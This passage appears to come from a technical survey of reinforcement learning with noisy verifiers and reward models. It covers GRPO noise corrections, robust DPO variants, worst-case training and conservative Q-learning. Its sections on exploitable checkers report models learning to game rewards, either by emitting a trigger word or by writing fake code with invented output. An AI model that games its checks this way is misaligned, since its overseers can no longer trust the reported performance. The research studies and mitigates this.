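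Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in checking answers. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation explained most of the rejections.

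If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, a wrong answer has an average reward of $\rho^{+}$ and a right one an average of $1-\rho^{-}$. The difference is

$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The rule-based checker above has $J=0.90$ and the language model $J=0.50$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\rho^{+}$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards leaves a gap of $J/\sigma$ between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. If $x$ is the model's probability of answering a question wrongly and $\eta$ the learning rate, their simplified model of training gives

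$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the model drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. In the paper's analysis, noise changes only the speed of learning as long as $J$ stays positive.

The change in speed can be larger than you would expect from $J$ alone. With a perfect checker, $\sigma$ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep $\sigma$ from shrinking. Late in training, halving the remaining errors multiplies the total number of steps by about 1.4 with a perfect checker, and by 2 with one that rejects some right answers.

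Real training runs are finite, and many include a KL penalty. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that with a fixed penalty, noise strictly lowers the final success rate, because it shrinks the reward signal but not the pull towards the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' own experiments on Python tasks, as tabulated by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy with $J=0.3$ was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on small Qwen2.5 models and school maths problems, adding compute by sampling more answers per question. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more compute.

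### A correction that GRPO cancels

A *backward* correction replaces the checker's reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^{+}}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, $J$ is 0.7. The corrected reward is 1.286 for an accepted answer and −0.143 for a rejected one. Its average is $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$ for a right answer and $0.1\times1.286-0.9\times0.143=0$ for a wrong one. So the corrected reward is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, as the rDPO loss is of the DPO loss.

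The correction has no effect in GRPO. It only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation cancels this, just as it cancels the change from 0 to −1 for wrong answers in the earlier example.

El Mansouri and colleagues point out this cancellation and offer two ways to avoid it. One is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The other is to still divide, but by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

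In Dr. GRPO the correction remains, but it only divides the ordinary advantage by $J$, so every answer to every question keeps its relative weight. With one pair of error rates for the whole data set, the correction multiplies the reward part of the objective by $1/J$, which is 1.43 in the example. Without a KL penalty, this amounts to a higher learning rate, and optimisers that adjust to the size of the gradient, such as Adam, largely cancel it. With a KL penalty, it has the same effect on the optimum as reducing the penalty by 30%.

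That makes over-correction much milder than in rDPO. If the checker is in fact perfect, a team that assumed $J=0.7$ has trained with a weaker KL penalty than it intended. The policy may drift further from the starting model, but the reward still ranks answers correctly and has a finite maximum.

It also affects how to read the results. El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors to a perfect checker for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and trained two small models with Dr. GRPO:

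| Model | $\rho^{+}$, $\rho^{-}$ | Perfect checker, no correction | Noisy checker, no correction | Noisy checker, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

With the lighter noise, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained with a perfect checker by more than five points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Since the correction only multiplies the reward, a simpler explanation is that the original balance between reward and KL penalty was poor for this model. Training with the perfect checker and the reward multiplied by 1.43 would test this, and would also directly measure the correction's effect when the checker makes no errors.

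The variant that keeps the division estimates the variance of the corrected rewards, subtracts the part that the assumed noise should have added, and divides by the square root of the remainder. Relative to ordinary GRPO, this gives more weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. On clean data, however, it subtracts variance that noise never added. In a large group, the remainder is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean corrected reward. With assumed error rates of 10% and 20%, it is negative whenever the checker accepts more than 80% or fewer than 10% of the answers. The method then substitutes a small positive floor, and dividing by its square root can produce very large advantages. With a perfect checker and a good model, this would happen on many questions, so the correction could change training considerably even though there are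 no errors to correct.

A comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues shows how much chance may affect their results. They ran GRPO with the corrected reward divided by its own standard deviation, which is algebraically identical to GRPO with no correction. With one reward model as the checker, the uncorrected run scored 76.5% and the corrected run 72.8%. With another, the scores were 72.4% and 73.1%. Because the two methods are identical, only chance or a detail of the implementation can explain the 3.7-point drop, though El Mansouri and colleagues interpret it as evidence that correcting the mean without the variance does harm. The full method gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same tests, less than that drop.

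The *forward* correction, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025 alongside a backward one, needs only the false-negative rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight of $\rho^{-}$ and a rejected one a weight of $-(1-\rho^{-})$. The average weight is then zero for a right answer and $-J$ for a wrong one, so the update moves probability away from wrong answers at any false-positive rate that keeps $J$ positive. But these weights equal the checker's reward minus the constant $1-\rho^{-}$, and subtracting a constant from all rewards changes only how much the policy gradient varies between samples, not its average.

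Gupta and Joshi note that the corrections are applied after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. If so, a fair test would compare a corrected run with an uncorrected one whose learning rate had been tuned equally well.

### Estimating the rate during training

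A developer who does not know the checker's error rates can measure them on answers whose correctness is known. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions and corrupted half of their correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. For GSM8K, that gives 747 right and 747 wrong answers, enough to estimate $J$ to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. They show that a wrong estimate changes only the factor by which the correction scales the update.

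If the checker makes no errors, it will make none on the calibration answers, so both estimated error rates will be exactly zero and the correction will have no effect. The remaining drawback is the loss of a fifth of the training questions. However, the estimates are reliable only if the calibration answers resemble the model's own. A checker that always rejects an altered number may still accept the mistakes the model makes in practice, and those mistakes change as the model learns.

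Cai and colleagues instead estimate the false-negative rate during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, they use a small language model to re-check about 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. The small model re-checks 40 of the rejected answers and finds that 10 were right. That implies about 100 wrongly rejected answers and, if all the accepted answers were correct, a false-negative rate of 100 in 700, or 14%. If the checker improves, or the model being trained learns to write answers in the format the checker expects, the estimate falls without anyone changing a setting.

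How close the correction gets to zero on clean data depends on the second checker. If all 400 rejections were justified but the second checker accepted wrong answers at the 33.6% rate quoted above, it would label about 134 of them false rejections. The estimated false-negative rate would then be 18%, even though the first checker had made no mistakes, and the correction would persist because of the second checker's errors. A more accurate second checker would reduce the problem but take more computing time.

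A developer with a second checker can also use its verdicts to correct rewards directly. In TinyV, another method in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a small model rechecks every answer the rule-based checker rejects, and the reward is restored if the model marks the answer correct. TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. If the rule-based checker never rejects a right answer and the small model never accepts a wrong one, the rewards are unchanged, but training still takes the extra time.

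### Random errors and natural errors

Corrections produce the largest gains when experimenters create the errors. With artificial false negatives that depended on an answer's format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of 2.3 to 6.7 points on maths when Dr. GRPO used real reward models as checkers. On programming tasks, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

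Uncorrected training sometimes tolerates a lot of random error, which leaves less for a correction to recover. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even when experimenters inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they inverted 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4. The effect also depends on how the errors are grouped. In another experiment, inverting all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than two points, but inverting 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7.

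The corrections fail when wrong reference answers match the mistakes the model tends to make. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with the model's own wrong answers as the references. Earlier researchers had used such data and concluded that training hardly needs correct labels. Zhu and Kang re-checked the supposedly wrong references with GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual inspection, and removed the 16.4% that turned out to be right.

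After this cleaning, training on only wrong references gave 9 points less accuracy on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, and no more than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was already 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong. With 50% wrong, Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction and four other modified algorithms, which all performed about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3 points below training on clean data. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed even though it was given the true error rates.

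The correction fails because $J$ can be negative for some questions and positive for others. When the reference is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so $\rho^{-}=1$. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match the wrong reference, $\rho^{+}=0.3$ and $J=-0.3$. When the reference is correct, $J=1$. A correction based on overall error rates multiplies both values by the same positive number, so the model still learns the wrong answers to questions with wrong references. Reversing the sign for only those questions would require knowing which references are wrong, and a developer who knew that could fix the references instead.

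Fixing annotation errors improves accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found human annotation errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Most of the work is in checking the examples. If the check finds no errors, the data and the baseline objective stay the same.

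Other errors change as the policy learns to exploit them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, but its arithmetic stayed mostly sound and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write fake code with a made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

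Before training, the model rarely produces such a trigger, so the measured false-positive rate can be close to zero and $J$ close to 1. A correction set at that point has almost no effect on training. As the model learns the trigger, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls towards zero. If $J$ reaches zero, rescaling cannot restore the signal. Re-checking only the rejected answers would not reveal the change, because the errors are all among the accepted ones.

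Even an accurate value of $J$ at the start would not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues found that training leveled off with a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value. In some cases, a checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors but caused a collapse. The model learned different habits from the two error patterns. In the same experiments, random false positives and false negatives, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly slowed learning.

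Occasional use of a trustworthy checker helped more with exploitable errors, though it did not remove them. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step meant that training was only delayed, where it had previously plateaued. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word. According to the survey, nobody has tested the backward or forward correction against this kind of error.

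## Training against the worst case within an adjustable set

The corrections for flipped labels and faulty checkers need an error rate and an assumption about how the errors arise. Distributionally robust optimisation, the worst-case training mentioned earlier, needs only a limit on how far the true distribution may lie from the training data. The developer trains against an imaginary adversary, who picks the worst distribution within that limit:

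$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta)]$$

Here $\hat P$ gives each of the $n$ training examples a weight of $1/n$, $D$ measures the distance between distributions, and $r$ is the radius of the set. The neutral setting is $r=0$, where the set contains only $\hat P$ and the objective is the ordinary average loss.

### The small-radius form and its premium

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the approximation for small $r$, given earlier, in a few lines. Let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence, $\frac1n\sum_i(np_i-1)^2$, where $p_i$ is the adversary's weight on example $i$. Write $p_i=1/n+u_i$. The weights sum to 1, so the $u_i$ sum to zero, and

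$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

The limit on the divergence means that $\sum_i u_i^2\le r/n$. If $s^2$ is the variance of the losses, $\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2=ns^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most $\sqrt{r/n}\,\sqrt{ns^2}$, so the worst case is

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{r\,s^2}$$

The adversary reaches this value by multiplying each example's weight by $1+\sqrt r\,z$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its loss exceeds the average. At $r=0.01$, an example three standard deviations above the average gains 30% in weight, and an example one standard deviation below loses 10%. Weights cannot be negative, so the formula is exact only if no loss is more than $1/\sqrt r$ standard deviations (here, ten) below the average.

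The formula also limits the premium. Let $\theta_0$ minimise the average loss and $\theta_r$ the worst case. Since no other parameters have a lower worst case than $\theta_r$,

$$\bar\ell(\theta_r)-\bar\ell(\theta_0)\ \le\ \sqrt r\,\big[s(\theta_0)-s(\theta_r)\big]$$

The average training loss thus rises by at most $\sqrt r$ times the fall in the standard deviation. If ordinary training ends with a standard deviation of 0.4, the rise at $r=0.01$ is at most 0.04. The rise is usually much smaller, because the average loss is flat around its minimum. For small $r$, the parameters move in proportion to $\sqrt r$, so the average loss rises in proportion to $r$.

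Anscombe expressed a premium as a percentage of the ordinary estimation error, and more data may not reduce that percentage. Suppose an engineer estimates the mean lifetime of a component from $n$ lifetimes that follow an exponential distribution, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. Long lifetimes have the highest losses, so the adversary gives them more weight. At $r=1/n$ the worst-case estimate is the sample mean plus one standard error. The squared bias then equals the variance, so the mean squared error doubles, which is a premium of 100% at any large sample size. A radius a tenth as large gives a premium of 10%.

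In linear regression with Gaussian errors, the same radius has a premium of zero in large samples. Errors of +2 and −2 have the same loss but pull the fitted line in opposite directions, so giving both extra weight doesn't move the line. Duchi and Namkoong show that, in general, a radius proportional to $1/n$ leaves the estimate's large-sample variance unchanged but adds a bias, which depends on how quickly the standard deviation of the loss changes near the ordinary optimum. The premium can also be negative. In an example they constructed to show this, the error of the worst-case estimate shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$, while ordinary training does no better than $1/\sqrt n$.

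### How the shape of the set matters

The radius of the set limits how far the distribution can shift, and its shape determines which examples gain weight and which lose it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the distribution of prompts vary within a given total variation distance. The adversary then moves some weight from the prompts with the lowest losses to those with the highest. If the prompts in deployment match those in training, the loss in performance from robust training falls on the prompts that the model already handles well. Duchi and Namkoong saw this pattern in classification, where performance improved on rare classes and fell slightly on common ones.

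*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets prompts, answers and labels vary together. This covers more threats, but when some pairs are mislabelled, the adversary gives them more weight, because a policy that has learned the true preferences has its highest losses on those pairs. Huber's loss instead limits their influence.

*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the same split between the two fields. Worst-case training emphasises large losses, while an optimistic version, which trains on the best distribution in the set, suppresses them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that the optimistic version reproduces many estimators from robust statistics. The approaches differ because the threats they address occur at different times. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024)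 explains that robust statistics deals with data contaminated before the analyst used them. Worst-case training suits cases where the training data are clean but the distribution changes at deployment.

Dr. DPO is optimistic in this sense, although *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* presents it as optimisation against the worst case. Its derivation picks the distribution with the highest log-likelihood, which is the one with the lowest loss. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss, Dr. DPO's objective and its worst-case counterpart are

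$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]\approx\bar\ell-\frac{s^2}{2\beta'}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\beta'}\big]\approx\bar\ell+\frac{s^2}{2\beta'}$$

for large $\beta'$. Both become DPO as $\beta'$ goes to infinity, but from opposite sides. The paper's own example has two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the second of them mislabelled. At $\beta'=0.1$ Dr. DPO gives them weights of 2 and 0, and a real worst case would give them weights of 0 and 2. At the recommended $\beta'=1$ the weights are 1.42 and 0.58.

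On Anthropic's human comparisons with no added flips, Dr. DPO raised the win rate from DPO's 54.4% to 56.7%, while conservative DPO and rDPO lowered it to 51.5% and 52.2%. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO fell to 49.0% and Dr. DPO rose to 61.7%. Corrupting that many labels should not improve a method by five points, so these win rates are probably quite noisy.

### Varying only the preference probabilities

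Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and answers fixed and let only the preference probabilities vary. They argue that a developer controls how prompts and answers enter the data, whereas human disagreement and judging errors persist however much data one collects. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, for instance from several annotators' votes. The adversary may replace it with any $p$ for which

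$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the radius. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst choice lies at the edge of this range, on the side that contradicts the policy. Unless that edge passes 0 or 1, the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|\beta h|$$

This is the small-radius form applied to one pair at a time, because $\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,|\beta h|$ is the standard deviation of the loss over the two possible labels. The extra term penalises confidence, most heavily when opinion is evenly split.

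On clean data the premium takes the form of underconfidence. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy settles at these probabilities for A:

| People who prefer A | DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 76.4% | 67.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At $\rho=0.1$ the policy learns nothing from any pair on which fewer than 65% of people agree.

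The last row shows a second way that DPO-PRO reduces to the baseline. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears, and DPO-PRO is exactly DPO at any radius. This happens even when the label is wrong, so DPO-PRO does not protect against flipped labels in the most common kind of preference data. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who want that protection replace 1 with $1-\epsilon$, which restores the penalty on every pair.

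*TPO* (2026) measures the distance between labels differently, and its fix still changes training when every label is correct. Its adversary may flip any observed label with probability up to $\rho$. Once the policy's ranking of a pair matches the label, the loss is that of conservative DPO with $\varepsilon=\rho$, which limits the policy's confidence even when the label is correct.

Kim and colleagues' experiments give a better test of the premium than most, because their zero-noise setting really is free of noise. The reward model that supplied the training probabilities for UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data, also scored the trained models. The table shows how often that model preferred the new answer to the chosen answer in the data set, at three rates of simulated label flips:

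| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

On clean data, the robust method scored 2.6 points lower than DPO at $\rho=0.1$ and higher than DPO at $\rho=0.008$. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, it scored lower than DPO at all three radii, by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

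The evidence that DPO-PRO protects against noise is less convincing. Kim and colleagues write that it beat the other methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but when 30% of labels are flipped, DPO does better in their own figures at all three radii. DPO-PRO does better than DPO at 60%, but most labels are then wrong, so the data favour the worse answer in each pair and any method that learns less from that data will look good.

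In the other task, a language model wrote reward functions for a programme that allocates health workers' phone calls to mothers. On clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. If these figures are accurate, DPO-PRO does 19.7 points worse than DPO on clean labels and 18.9 points better on flipped ones, so it would be worth using only if noise of that size were more likely than not. But the 19.7-point gap may be partly chance, because the table gives no measure of spread and both robust methods did far better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, as Dr. DPO did on Anthropic's data.

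### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

The uncertain quantity can also be the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) assume that the proxy reward has correlation $\kappa$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a trusted reference policy produces. Their occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for visiting situations and actions that differ from the reference policy's. The penalty's coefficient contains the factor $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, so the penalty vanishes when $\kappa = 1$.

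Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation. Rescale the proxy $\tilde R$ so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set, on the same scale, is then $\kappa\tilde R$ plus $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times some other reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary picks the other reward to hurt the policy as much as possible, and the objective becomes

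$$\max_\pi\ \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between what the policy does and what the reference policy does. A policy that shifts its behaviour exactly in proportion to the proxy reward has $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2$ and pays no penalty. ORPO would still penalise it.

At $\kappa=1$ the penalty vanishes and the objective is the proxy reward, but only for policies that avoid actions the reference policy never takes. Correlation is averaged over the reference policy's behaviour, so it doesn't limit the reward of those actions. Even when the proxy is exact everywhere, the set still contains reward functions that give them arbitrarily low values. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantee to policies that avoid them.

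The set also does not shrink by itself when the proxy is exact, because the developer chooses $\kappa$. Suppose a policy earns a proxy reward one standard deviation above the reference policy's, with $\chi^2=5$. If the proxy is exact, the true improvement is also 1. Under the objective, the policy scores 0.71 when $\kappa=0.99$, 0.03 when $\kappa=0.9$ and −1.43 when $\kappa=0.4$, while the reference policy always scores 0. A developer who assumes a correlation of 0.4 would therefore reject a much better policy and keep the reference policy.

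Liu and colleagues tried several values in each of five environments and kept the one with the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for traffic control, 0.4 for both a language model and a tomato-watering game, 0.7 for pandemic policy and 0.9 for glucose monitoring. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and competitive true rewards. All five environments come from research on reward hacking and have flawed proxies, so the results show how well the method protects against a flawed proxy but not how much performance it gives up when the proxy is exact.

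A narrower set can reduce the pessimism. In a variant of the method, the adversary can change only the weights on known reward features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This variant had the best worst-case return over rewards built from those features, but it did worse when the true reward depended on a feature that wasn't included.

### Reweighting answers whose advantage could change sign

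*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst case to each answer separately. Its method, SignCert-PO, builds on Dr. GRPO, where an answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average. If an error in the reward model flips the sign of $A$, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

A reward model usually turns an answer into a list of numbers, its features, and then takes a weighted sum of them. If $v$ is the difference between an answer's features and the group's average features, and $w$ is the list of weights, then $A=w\cdot v$. Changing $w$ by an amount of length $e$ changes $A$ by at most $e\,\|v\|$. The smallest change that flips the sign is therefore

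$$D=\frac{|A|}{\|v\|}$$

and the worst advantage within radius $e$ is $A\,(1-e/D)$. SignCert-PO uses this value in place of $A$.

With $e=0.2$, an answer with $D=2$ keeps 90% of its advantage, because the reward model would have to change ten times as much as the radius allows before the sign flipped. At $D=0.25$ the multiplier is 0.2, so the answer has little effect on training. At $D=0.1$ it is −1, and training pushes the answer as hard as it would without the adjustment, but in the opposite direction. Multipliers can fall far below −1, but only for answers with tiny advantages, and the reversed push never exceeds $e\,\|v\|$. However, the push jumps at zero, so training suppresses an answer that scores just above the group's average and reinforces a similar one that scores just below it.

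The more common approach applies one worst-case reward model to all answers. Ono and colleagues show that for a reward model of this form, this adds a single correction to the policy's ordinary gradient, from a penalty of $e$ times the length of the policy's average feature vector. The correction ignores which answers the reward model scores reliably. SignCert-PO takes this into account, but it assumes a different worst-case reward model for every answer, which is more pessimistic than any single reward model could be.

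At $e=0$ every multiplier is 1 and the method is Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues set $e$ in each batch to a chosen quantile of the values of $D$. At a quantile of 0.4, about 40% of the answers have $D<e$ and a negative multiplier, so training would push them the wrong way even if the reward model were perfect. Doubling every reward would double both $D$ and $e$, leaving the multipliers unchanged. With a small fixed $e$, a reward model that separated answers clearly would produce large values of $D$ and multipliers near 1, so training would come close to the baseline.

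### Win rates and the finding of no harm

Ono and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model as the true judge. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how often the gold model preferred the result to a reference answer. Three other cautious methods took part. UWO penalises disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, BSPO keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data support, and AdvPO optimises against a pessimistic reward within a confidence region. The win rates, in per cent, were:

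| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
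| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

UWO did worse than plain Dr. GRPO in all four summarisation settings, by 7 to 26 points. BSPO had the best result with the 1.5B Qwen model but was 27 points below plain training with the 3B Qwen model. AdvPO lost 9 points in one setting. SignCert-PO did worse than plain training only once, by 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. Several of the UWO, BSPO and AdvPO figures come from a single run.

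The largest gain, 39 points with Pythia 1B, comes mostly from a late collapse of the baseline, Dr. GRPO, which reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Stopping Dr. GRPO at the right moment would have recovered most of the difference, though a developer without the gold model would not know when to stop. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time. It still needs the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when that penalty was very small.

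Ono and colleagues conclude that SignCert-PO does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. They base this on proxies trained with more preference data, from 116,000 pairs up to 2.3 million. Their full results on summaries support it for one model family and contradict it for the other:

| Policy and proxy data | Dr. GRPO | Quantile 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
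| Pythia 1B, 116,000 pairs | 21.0 | 20.3 | 30.1 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 53.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 2.3 million pairs | 64.1 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 43.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 116,000 pairs | 66.9 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.3 million pairs | 95.3 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 96.9 | 94.9 |

With 2.3 million pairs, the Qwen policy did about as well at every quantile as under plain training, even with half the multipliers negative. The reversed answers mostly have small advantages, which limits the damage. The Pythia policy lost 8 to 21 points. Ono and colleagues consider the Pythia proxy overfitted, yet during plain training it agreed with the gold model on 59.8% of comparisons, more than any Pythia proxy trained on less data.

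The choice of quantile matters as much as the method. Pythia did best at a quantile of 0.4 with the small data set, but that setting would have lowered the Qwen result from 66.9% to 60.1%. Ono and colleagues used the gold model's evaluations to choose the settings for every method, and a developer who had such a model would have little need for a proxy.

None of these proxies was exact. Even with 2.3 million pairs, the Qwen proxy agreed with the gold model on only about 70% of comparisons during plain training. Training policies directly on the gold model's scores, with and without SignCert-PO, would measure the premium with an exact reward.

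## Conservative penalties and constraints in reinforcement learning

Worst-case training looks for the reward or data distribution that would hurt a policy most. In reinforcement learning, developers can be cautious in simpler ways, by penalizing actions for which there is little evidence or by setting a limit that the policy must respect. A penalty usually changes every training step, even when there is no threat, whereas a limit changes nothing while the policy stays within it.

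### Why fixed data inflate the value of untried actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment logs, and cannot test actions itself. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, which is the total discounted reward it expects after taking that action. The training target for this estimate is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimated value of the action the policy would take next. The policy picks that action for its high estimated value, which may simply be an overestimate.

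Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and our estimates of those values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 0.15 too high. Training passes this excess back to the value of the preceding step. If this happens at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the excess grows to about a hundred times its original size.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that can interact with its environment corrects an overestimate of an action's value by taking the action and observing the result. When the agent learns only from fixed data, these errors remain, and they tend to be worst for actions that are rare or absent in the data.

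### A penalty that more data does not remove

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy $\pi$ favours and raises the values of actions in the data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the squared error keeps the values of actions in the data close to their targets, so with a well-chosen $\alpha$ the penalty should mostly lower the values of other actions. At $\alpha=0$ the objective is ordinary Q-learning.

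The threat is absent if the data cover every action so thoroughly that every estimate is exact. CQL still changes the values in that case. For a single decision, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$Q(a)=r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}-1\right)$$

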